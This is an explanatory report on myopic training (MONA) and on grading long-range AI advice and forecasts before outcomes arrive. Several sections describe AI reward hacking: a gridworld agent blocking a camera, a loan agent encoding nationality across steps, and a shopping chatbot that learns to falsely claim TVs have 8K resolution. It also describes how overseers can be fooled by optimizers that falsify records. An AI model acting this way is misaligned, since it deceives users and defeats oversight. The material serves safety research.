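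The team repeated the comparison with a neural network, averaging ten runs of each method. MONA again led to the intended behavior, while ordinary training led to hacking. In another test, they started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior in all three trials. This is evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

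A longer horizon doesn't always increase reward, however. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, while another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first path again. Because of cases like this, Farquhar and colleagues couldn't prove a general rule for how much each added step improves performance. They also couldn't prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks, since an agent may take the first step of one because that step happens to score well immediately.

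### What happens when the overseer checks results

An obvious way to improve approval is to see what an action leads to before scoring it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a model that was no longer being trained used it to make a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still received credit for only one step, but the decisions came to depend on nationality again.

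This approval gave the agent a reason to influence the frozen model, though not to cooperate with its own later self. A summary received higher approval if it led that model to the rewarded decision, and nationality was the best predictor of which decision would be rewarded. In terms of the diagram, a chain of arrows now ran from the summary through a later decision to the approval.

Because of this result, the researchers tested whether the original hack had needed two coordinated steps. They gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the agent had little advantage over the frozen model, so the hack needed little coordination. Later the advantage grew, which suggests the agent had learned to coordinate its two steps.

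Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to set approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe. The table shows each one applied to a city that asks for advice every year.

| How the overseer sets approval | The city's version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | Engineers ask whether the advice helps a plan they could carry out | They reject good advice that they couldn't follow up |
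| Predicts the action's value if the agent continues | Engineers estimate what the advice is worth with the adviser still helping | They miss benefits they can't foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor | A prediction market estimates the city's recorded losses | Traders may foresee a falsified register and not mention it |
| Finishes the task itself and looks at the result | Engineers play out the next twenty years in a simulator | The advice may lead them to complete a hack without knowing it |
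| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | The adviser plays out the twenty years | The score rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in the real world | The city waits for the results | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

The MONA paper expects that the best choice of approval will often be a prediction of the action's value assuming the agent continues, and its main experiments used approval of this kind.

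Reviewers who check results to improve their approval therefore have to consider how those results affect the score. They can study every flood plan other cities have tried, because those results don't depend on the advice they are about to score. They can also use a simulator to learn that wetlands fill with silt. But if they base approval only on the simulator's total of recorded losses, they reward the adviser for anything that lowers that total. They have a better chance of noticing something wrong if they watch how the simulated losses came down. Lindner similarly argued that someone who sees in a simulation that a drug makes its users approve of it will be more skeptical than someone who has already taken the drug.

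Filan argued that a partly informed overseer may do worse than an ignorant one, because it may reward a step that it expects to lead to a good record without seeing that the record will be falsified. An overseer who can't foresee the good record won't reward the step, and one who also foresees the falsification will reject it. Lindner agreed, though he thought these last two cases more likely.

Filan's example of the dangerous case was an AI that sets up another optimizer, such as a computer program or a company. An overseer may correctly predict that the optimizer will reach its target without knowing how. For instance, a flood adviser might propose hiring a contractor whose pay rises as recorded damage falls. The reviewers could approve the contract because they expect it to work, then discover that the contractor lowered recorded damage by discouraging residents from filing claims. Lindner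 said that an overseer who approves such a proposal is in effect giving the outcome reward early. He knew of no general way to design approval that avoids this.

### Move 37 and the cost of being understandable

When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its move 37 in the second game at first looked like a mistake to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. MONA does not reward a move for the eventual win, so the win could not make up for people's failure to approve the move when it was played.

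Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback because an agent's incomprehensible strategy may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and overseers can't always tell which. In Go, a surprising move that wins is a good move because the reward is perfectly specified, but few real tasks have such a reward. At the time, the researchers considered MONA probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed it mainly for much more capable systems whose reward hacking people can't reliably detect.

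Despite its loss of performance, MONA can do better than copying people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to collect after it, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert from every starting point. Suppose the city's engineers would start by raising the wall and end up saving $60 million, but starting with a wetland would save $65 million even if the engineers made all the later decisions. The adviser recommends the wetland, then looks for a similar improvement the next year, so it does at least as well as the engineers.

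But suppose that buying out the lowest district would save $100 million if the city followed it with steps the engineers would never think of, and only $40 million if the engineers chose the later steps. The approval for the buyout reflects the $40 million, so the adviser still recommends the wetland. A far-sighted agent with an accurate reward could find the better plan, much as AlphaGo found Move 37.

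Lindner thought MONA could still reach a significantly superhuman level, enough to automate alignment research, for example. He told Filan that he often recognizes a student's research proposal as excellent although he wouldn't have thought of it himself. Feedback from someone like him might therefore train an agent that is much better at research than he is, and feedback from stronger researchers could do more. He didn't claim that MONA would match outcome training with a well-specified reward, and he said it was very hard to know how far MONA could go.

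Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought Move 37 might be less of a problem than it seems. Lee thought hard about his reply to AlphaGo's move, and commentators found the move unusual but could see some sense in it. A top professional might have rated it highly, though a strong amateur would not have. Other discoveries by Go programs, especially in the opening, make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead. An overseer with time to explore the consequences could learn to approve many of these moves, though each score would take more work.

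Collecting approval is part of MONA's capability tax. Lindner said it takes a lot of work, probably more than the simpler training calculation saves. In some experiments, MONA partly made up for this by helping the agent find good first steps sooner, which made its later exploration more productive.

### A follow-up with learned approval

In practice, approval would come from imperfect people or models, not from an exact calculation. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, tried replacing the exact approval with learned approval. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the MONA team had released. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7 percent. MONA with exact approval ended with no hacking and the intended behavior in 99.9 percent of cases. Because these figures come from the team's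 own data, they are not an independent replication of the neural-network training.

For the new experiments, Heath trained two simple classifiers on samples of the agent's behavior. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval score was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

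| Training | Hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run by Heath | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The drop from 99.9 to 11.9 percent is not good evidence of how much learned approval reduces performance, because the best new run had only 1,536 training steps, while the original runs had about a million. Heath attributes the low figure mainly to too little training and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. None of the new runs exceeded 3,072 steps, most used a single seed, and all took place in versions of the same gridworld. Longer training might restore the agent's competence or bring back the hacking.

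One of the classifiers had also learned from examples what hacking looks like, an advantage that MONA is supposed to do without. A city whose reviewers already had labeled examples of every way to falsify a damage register would need a myopic adviser much less.

### From two steps to ten years

The language-model tasks have two steps and the gridworld has at most fifty moves, but they differ from a ten-year question even more in how little the overseers had to forecast. In the coding task, the grader only had to check whether the tests were correct. In the gridworld, the researchers computed the future exactly and then added errors. No overseer had to judge how an action would turn out years later in a world it only partly understood, which is most of the difficulty in judging a flood plan.

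Farquhar and colleagues also designed all three tasks to have a faulty reward, the condition most favorable to myopic training. The experiments show that myopic training can outperform long-horizon training when an agent can exploit the long-run reward. They don't measure how much performance myopic training loses when that reward is accurate and success requires long planning. The tasks resemble the situation of a city with an unreliable damage register. If the city had an excellent river simulator and honest records, these results would give it little reason to expect the myopic adviser to do better.

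Ordinary training doesn't always produce the hack, either. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents explored such arrangements and then settled into the same competitive bidding as under MONA. The researchers called the result inconclusive and thought problems with the training setup were the most likely cause.

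Step size matters too, because a complete flood plan is a single step, and MONA doesn't protect against tricks inside it. Lindner advised using the largest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. Larger steps give the model more room to find good strategies, provided the overseer can still evaluate them.

Lindner said the team had hoped to include realistic demonstrations but struggled to get multi-step training to work on language models. By the 2025 interview, he expected this to be much easier. Filan proposed a test in Go. Researchers would train a program using a good amateur player's approval, then measure how far it surpassed that player. A typical game lasts about 200 moves and has an accurate final reward, so the experiment would measure a loss of performance that the MONA tasks could not. Lindner called it a great proposal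 and thought a graduate student could plausibly carry it out. Go has fixed rules, though, so the experiment would not show how well an overseer can judge a flood plan when the river's behavior may change.

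## Grading answers before their consequences arrive

Nobody can grade a ten-year plan by its results until ten years have passed, so even a competing system trained on outcomes has to learn from some earlier signal.

A long-range forecast is a simple example of an answer that is hard to grade early. For the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked an AI forecasting system how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. Five minutes later, it answered 7 percent. Scoring that answer may have to wait until 2040, and even then one result will reveal little, because a forecaster who had said 20 percent wouldn't be surprised either if the rate didn't halve.

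Developers have five main substitutes for a result that has not yet arrived: past questions with known outcomes, short-range questions, expert judgment, simulated consequences, and the consistency of the system's answers with one another.

### Past questions with known outcomes

A developer can take a question from 2024, hide everything published since, and score the system's answer at once. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a small language model this way. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and picked a random date in the life of each question. The model read news headlines from before that date and gave a probability, p. Its reward was

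−(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Without the minus sign, this is the Brier score, and lower is better.

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 30 percent chance, a forecast of 30 percent has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Forecasts of 50 percent and zero do worse, with expected scores of 0.25 and 0.30.

The model saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeated exposure taught it the answers instead of how to forecast. In a second run, the researchers added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They then tested the model on 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The original model scored 0.215, where lower is better. Seven combined runs of the trained model scored 0.190, slightly better than the 0.202 of o1, a much larger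 OpenAI model. The market price scored 0.151, so training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market.

Training with a sound scoring rule still produced some poor forecasts. A model trained with one standard algorithm, without safeguards, gave probabilities below 10 percent or above 90 percent in 39 percent of its forecasts. It gave Donald Trump zero chance of saying "Ukraine" 20 times at a press conference. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to a step in the algorithm that rescales the rewards for each question, which shrinks the penalty for a rare, confident mistake. Without that step, only 8 percent of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers began to switch between English and Chinese.

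Others have since reported gains from similar training. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes Foresight-32B, a model trained with the method of *Future-as-Label* (2026). On Metaculus questions held back from training, it scored 0.179, against 0.211 for an untuned model about seven times its size (lower is better). According to the synthesis, some results of this kind come from private tests on past events, and nobody knows how well those models do on open questions.

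Tests on past events can flatter a forecaster in several ways:

- The model may have learned the outcome from its training text. Asking it to pretend otherwise doesn't work. According to the Metaculus synthesis, one study measured a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when researchers tried this.
- A search engine may give an article the wrong date and so reveal the future. Turtel and colleagues had another AI model look for such leaks and removed the affected questions.
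- The set of resolved questions may be biased. Today, the question "Will the river top the wall before 2046?" can have a final answer only if the river has already done so. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions that were due to close by the time they built the set.

Such results can be fragile. One widely discussed claim is that an AI system beat the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). But the system was ahead only after its developers had statistically adjusted its probabilities, and an informal check on other questions didn't reproduce the result.

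Past records are less useful for grading plans than for grading forecasts. If a city built a wall in 2006, its records show what happened with the wall, but not what a wetland would have saved. A plan unlike anything cities have tried has no record to score it against. The model would also have to know nothing about events after 2006, or it could recommend defenses against floods it had read about. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an AI with no knowledge of modern events as the ideal setup for testing long-range forecasts. Such a model would have far less text to learn from.

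### Short-range questions as a guide to long-range skill

Open questions avoid most of these leaks because nobody knows the answers when the system makes its forecast. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses only such questions. It compares AI models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, who outperformed every model in 2024.

Superforecasters may no longer be ahead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published its latest comparison, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also within the margin of error, but closer to its edge (p-values of about 0.15). Half of the overall score comes from questions about data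 series such as stock prices, where fast research helps a lot. The other half comes from questions on prediction platforms, where Cassi's system became the first named AI system to rank above the median superforecaster.

The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects that the superforecasters in that sample worked mostly alone and updated little, though superforecasters do better in teams. It also raises the problem of copying. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August, found that none reliably beat the price after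 allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A forecaster can score well by copying a good price, but can't do so on questions without a market, such as those about a city's new flood plan.

Tournaments provide separate evidence. Teams of Metaculus's best human forecasters outscored teams of the best bots in four successive quarters up to mid-2025. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In August, a forecaster who works with an AI company had cautioned in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments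 are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. The entrants also aren't necessarily the best human forecasters.

These results favor the claim that a system can become good at foresight through training that scores each answer separately. But the leading forecasters run on general-purpose language models, which developers also train in other ways, including with rewards for later results. Turtel and colleagues tested single-answer scoring more cleanly, and their model stayed well behind the market.

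The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, far short of the twenty years the city wants to know about. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises a similar problem. When it appeared in March 2026, most of the benchmark's resolved questions were those with the shortest horizons. Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

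Short-range scores may also miss what separates a good long-range forecaster from a bad one. Two advisers might both put this year's chance of a flood at 1 percent, but one thinks the chance will stay there and the other thinks it will grow by 8 percent a year as the climate warms. In the third year, their forecasts differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too little for any plausible number of local flood seasons to show who is right. Over twenty years, the first adviser's forecasts imply an 18 percent chance of at least one flood, and the second's imply a 37 percent chance.

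In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks to humanity, along with some nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well. Their short-range accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the distant future.

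Forecasting skill may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects either. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. They usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when a trend departs from its history. Some experts count these errors as one large miss, because the outcomes of the AI questions are correlated. Forecasts for a river whose flood patterns are changing could miss in the same way.

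Comparing plans also requires conditional forecasts, such as what the losses will be if the city builds a wall. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these around November 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best humans. High scores on ForecastBench are therefore weaker evidence that an adviser can compare plans than that it can predict events.

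### Expert judgment before the results

Reviewers who approve a plan are themselves forecasting how it will turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how well such judgments hold up once someone has done the work. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas about language models, some written by human researchers and others by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea (19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas in total). They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

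| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Early reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on every measure, but the AI ideas' scores then fell significantly more and ended up lower on all of them. The human ideas' final lead was not significant when each idea counted once, so the AI ideas may have been just as good, but the early reviewers were wrong to think them better.

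An error shared by all the AI ideas would leave their ranking unchanged, but the ranking was also in doubt. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For effectiveness scores, it was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. If approval predicted the results of flood plans this poorly, the city would do about as well choosing a plan at random. But with about 20 ideas in each group, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation below roughly 0.4. Disagreement between reviewers also weakens the measured correlation, so the true relationship could be stronger.

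The written reviews help explain the drop. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would succeed. One called a proposal solid if the experiments worked, but added that this was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, nearly all reviewers considered the measured results, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had overlooked. Some AI ideas also included impractical plans. Six proposed evaluations by human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money, and one relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Leaving out the six ideas didn't change the conclusion.

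A city's reviewers could make the same mistakes. They might rate a wetland highly on the assumption that the landowners will sell, or approve a warning system that depends on gauges nobody has installed. Checking these points in the first week would improve approval without waiting for a flood. The reviewers would have more trouble with a sound method that turns out not to work. However, the study covered only prompting techniques that a researcher could test within three months, and flood engineers may know more about walls than the study's reviewers knew about new prompts.

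The Metaculus synthesis describes an automated search for a prompt that would bring GPT-4.1's forecasts closer to the site's crowd forecast. The search found one, but on about 350 live questions scored by their outcomes, the new prompt earned 2.76 points per question, while the original earned 4.71. Metaculus lists many possible explanations, including out-of-date crowd forecasts. In this small example, the system got better at matching present judgment but worse at the task. Expertise alone does not solve the problem either. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field.

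Si and colleagues suggest using the results of past papers to train a model to predict how well an idea will work. Such a model could rate thousands of ideas with the resources needed for a few experiments, and it would base its ratings on results rather than impressions. But it would still be a forecaster, with all the difficulties of using past questions, and it would have blind spots like any other overseer.

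### Simulated consequences

A developer can simulate the results of an answer and show them to reviewers, instead of asking reviewers to imagine them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. For example, a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution might have to choose among three models. The chatbot can see a table of the models' features, but the shopper can't and has to ask.

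In the ordinary version of the training, a large language model played the shopper and rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the hindsight version, the simulated shopper first decided what to buy and learned whether the product met the requirement, then gave a rating. The researchers also calculated the true value of each decision, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. For each kind of advice, they used 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

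With immediate ratings, the shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their decisions fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With ratings made in hindsight, satisfaction and true value rose together. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

They then tested trained chatbots on 200 people. Ratings given right after the conversation barely distinguished the two versions. The one trained on immediate ratings got 3.74 out of 5, and the one trained with hindsight got 3.69. Once people had learned whether their purchase met the requirement, they rated the first 2.65 and the second 3.71. The average true value was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second, and the rates of regret were 64 and 23 percent.

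Liang and colleagues argue that the method can remove the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is inaccurate. A reviewer who predicts the outcome relies on beliefs that the chatbot has just shaped. A simulation that never sees the conversation has errors too, but the chatbot can't increase them by describing a product more favorably. But an error in the simulation can still reward bad advice. If the city's river model leaves out silt, every wetland will look better than it is, and an honest adviser will recommend too many of them.

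The outcomes in the shopping task were also easy to simulate. A table lists whether a television has 8K resolution, and the shopper finds out immediately. A simulation for a flood plan has to cover twenty years of rain, building and politics, with no table to check it against. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes with several stages will need more elaborate simulations. Their experiment shows that hindsight can correct ratings when the developer can simulate it well.

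Simulated worlds can also test an adviser's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to study whether AI systems can tell causes from coincidences. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on, as often as they like. This lets them observe what the decision caused, whereas a city that builds a wall can't see what would have happened without it. The game is simpler than the real world, but it may still show how much less accurate a system is on conditional and causal forecasts than on ordinary ones.

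### Consistency between answers

Some errors can be detected before the outcome is known. If an adviser gives a 40 percent chance that a flood will top the wall by the end of 2030 and a 30 percent chance by the end of 2035, at least one answer is wrong. The second period includes the first, so its probability can't be lower.

A trader could profit from this mistake if the adviser were willing to bet at its own odds. The bets could be tickets, one for each date, that pay $1 if the flood comes by then. The trader would sell the adviser the 2030 ticket for $0.40 and buy the 2035 ticket from it for $0.30, which leaves the trader with $0.10.

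| When the flood comes | Trader pays on the 2030 ticket | Trader collects on the 2035 ticket | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |
| From 2031 to 2035 | $0 | $1 | $1.10 |
| Later or never | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

The trader gains at least $0.10 whether or not the river floods, without knowing anything about floods. Developers can run the same kind of check on twenty-year questions today. The chances of a flood and of no flood should add up to 100 percent, and so should the chances of a complete set of alternatives, such as no flood, one flood, or more than one. Singh and Yee apply the same idea to approval scores by comparing a position's value this year and next.

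Current systems often fail such checks. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 and a news search on a large set of ForecastBench questions, along with related questions that another model had written. They then compared ways to repair the inconsistencies. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. Having an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but it made accuracy 4 percent worse.

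Consistency checks can expose a bad set of answers but can't identify a good one. Suppose an adviser gives an event a 40 percent chance of happening by one date and a 30 percent chance of happening by a later date. These forecasts are inconsistent, and the nearest consistent repair is 35 percent for both dates. If the true chances are 20 and 30 percent, the repair improves the first forecast but makes the second, which was correct, wrong. The adviser could also pass the check by answering 90 and 95 percent, or by being wrong in the same way about everything.

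Yuan and colleagues got the best results from a small model that they trained to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each. It improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent and reduced the different kinds of inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 percent. They also trained the model on the real outcomes of past questions, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from consistency alone.

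An adviser that learns to pass these checks might also stop revealing its mistakes. A city could reserve some checks for testing and leave them out of training. For example, it could ask one day for the expected losses in each district, ask on another day, in a separate session, for the city's total, and see whether the district figures add up to that total.

### Which signals keep the objective myopic

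Farquhar and colleagues say that approval should not depend on direct observations of what the agent's action led to, a rule that excludes several existing methods for scoring steps automatically. Under this rule, whether the answer could have changed a signal matters more than how much the signal reveals about the future.

| Signal | Can the answer change the real events behind its score? | What the adviser can gain from |
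|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of past questions | No, they have already happened | Accuracy, or leaked knowledge of the outcome |
| Open questions, with forecasts kept secret until they close | No | Accuracy |
| Open questions, with forecasts that people see and use | Yes | Accuracy, or making the forecast come true |
| Expert ratings given now | No | Good plans, or persuasive ones |
| Simulated consequences | No | Whatever works in the simulation |
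| Consistency among answers given together | No | Agreement, whether or not the answers are true |
| Agreement with its own later answers | Yes | Influence over what it will say later |
| Results of carrying out its plan or idea | Yes | Anything that improves the recorded result |

Training on outcomes can leave the objective myopic. Turtel and colleagues rewarded their model by comparing its forecasts with what had happened. Nobody acted on the forecasts, and the results were already on record, so no forecast could have changed them. Their method isn't outcome feedback as this report uses the term, despite the paper's title.

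Training on open questions is harder to classify. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a system that trains forecasting agents on a live stream of questions and rewards them based on real outcomes. These rewards depend on events after the answer, so the training isn't strictly myopic. If the forecasts stay secret, the agent still has nothing to gain from influencing the world. But if people read them or trade on them before the question closes, a forecast can help make itself come true. FutureSearch, the company whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, already uses its AI's forecasts to bet on the prediction market Kalshi. If a company also trained its AI on the questions it bet on, it would reintroduce outcome feedback.

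The same distinction applies to research. A model that rates ideas by the results of other people's past papers keeps the objective myopic. Si and colleagues also propose rewarding an idea based on the results of its own experiments, which would make the objective non-myopic. An adviser trained that way could earn more reward by proposing experiments that are likely to look successful, even if they teach little.

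Simulations fall in between. No real event affects the score, so the adviser gains nothing by influencing the actual river. But any trick that works in the simulator will still raise the score, such as one that lowers the damage recorded in a simulated register. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem because they could check the product itself. A city would need a simulator that records the water in the houses as well as the claims residents file.

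The city's reviewers can still learn from the adviser's earlier plans. If a wetland built on its advice fills with silt by 2032, they can score new wetland plans lower in 2033. The old plan keeps the score it received, so no answer gains or loses from its own results. Consequence-invariant training, the stricter standard of Bengio and colleagues, would forbid learning from the silted wetland, because the effects of past advice would enter the data that trains the next version.

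## How large the capability cost is

Suppose the city's reviewers grade plans as well as anyone can before the floods come, and a rival system's plan still saves more. The loss in capability could have at least four sources. Only one of them, the lack of credit for later rewards, necessarily comes with a myopic objective. The other three are limits that people often place on an oracle for other reasons.

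| What the adviser lacks | The city's version | A comparison that changes only this | Does a myopic objective require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit from later rewards | The flood in year 9 doesn't affect the plan's score | The same model and supervision, with and without credit for later steps | Yes |
| A chance to gather information | The adviser can't look up soil surveys or test a pump | The same scoring, with and without research tools | No, if it finishes its research before it answers |
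| Follow-up with the user | The adviser can't ask which losses matter most | The same scoring, with and without permission to ask | No, if the overseer values good questions |
| Carrying out the plan | City staff build the wetland and run the gates | The same advice, carried out by people or by the system | No, but each action needs its own score |

Studies rarely change only one of these at a time. A test might compare a chatbot that answers from memory with an agent that has a browser and ten hours to work. It could find a large gap without showing whether myopia caused any of it. The effects of the parts also don't simply add together. For example, the ability to run an experiment is of little use to an adviser that can't come back to the city with the result.

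### Rewards that look past the next reply

The MONA experiments best isolate the effect of giving an agent credit for later rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues deliberately used faulty rewards, so the myopic agents did better than the non-myopic ones. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tests a case where looking ahead should help. Developers usually train chatbots to produce the best next reply, which does little to reward finding out what the user really wants.

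Wu and colleagues instead reward a reply according to the expected quality of the whole conversation. They estimate this by having another language model simulate the user for a few more exchanges. The score combines success at the task with a rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words but leaves several choices open. One reply guesses at those choices and writes a program that turns out to be wrong. The other asks a clarifying question about the user's preferences. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the program. Both replies scored zero on a test of correctness, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question scored slightly higher than the program when efficiency and engagement were added to the score, and much higher when the later exchanges were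 simulated.

They trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and compared them with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask more questions. The table shows one of the trained versions. Each figure is out of 100.

| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained to look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a document to the one the user had in mind | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
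| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Correct answers to hard mathematics problems | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

These gains don't measure how much short-sighted scoring reduces capability, because neither comparison model had received any of the extra training. The trained version therefore also benefited from practice at such conversations. The same problem affects a study in which 201 people wrote documents with one of the chatbots. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained chatbot, and people finished 10.4 percent faster than with the original model.

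In a separate comparison on the document task, Wu and colleagues varied only whether the reward was based on the immediate reply alone or also on the next one, two or three exchanges. Including later exchanges produced better documents and shorter, more engaging conversations. Longer windows generally helped more, and two exchanges gave the best balance between the gain and the computation needed for simulation. This is good evidence that rewarding only the immediate reply makes a chatbot worse.

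However, a myopic objective still allows an overseer to score a reply by what they expect it to lead to. Suppose the city's request to cut "flood losses" could equally well refer to damaged buildings or to lost business. A plan for the right aim is worth $100 million to the city, and a plan for the wrong one is worth $40 million. Answering immediately is therefore worth $70 million on average, while asking which aim the city meant is worth nearly $100 million. Reviewers who score only the plan in front of them would give the question no credit, but reviewers who score the results they expect would rate it above an immediate plan. Both kinds of scoring are myopic because the score is final before the city replies.

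The reward in *CollabLLM* also comes from a simulated conversation, before any real user has replied. The experiment therefore measures how much performance drops when scoring ignores a response's consequences. An overseer who considers likely consequences when approving responses could avoid that drop. The experiment doesn't show that a model's reward must depend on real later events for it to perform well.

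### Gathering information before the answer

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the general case for a large capability loss. Gwern defines a tool AI as a system confined to informational work, such as classification or prediction, while people decide what to do and do it. Gwern argues that agents will be more useful than such tools, because people want results more than advice, and more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can learn and reason more efficiently.

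In the argument about intelligence, "action" is a broad term that includes choosing which parts of a document to study, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. Gwern cites a result for a simple problem in which a learner needs about 1/ε random examples to reduce its error to ε, but only a number proportional to log(1/ε) if it picks the examples itself.

Suppose a floodgate starts to leak at some water level between 0 and 10 meters, and the city wants to find that level to within 10 centimeters. Testing randomly chosen levels would take on the order of a hundred tests. If the adviser always tests the middle of the remaining range, seven tests are enough.

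Gwern's other examples include AlphaGo, which learned to predict human moves and then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Experts avoid terrible moves, so a system trained only on records of their play may not know how to respond to such moves. An adviser that has read only about well-run flood defenses might have a similar gap in its knowledge.

The essay also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. It can therefore do at least as well as the tool, and better when acting helps. Gwern adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploration.

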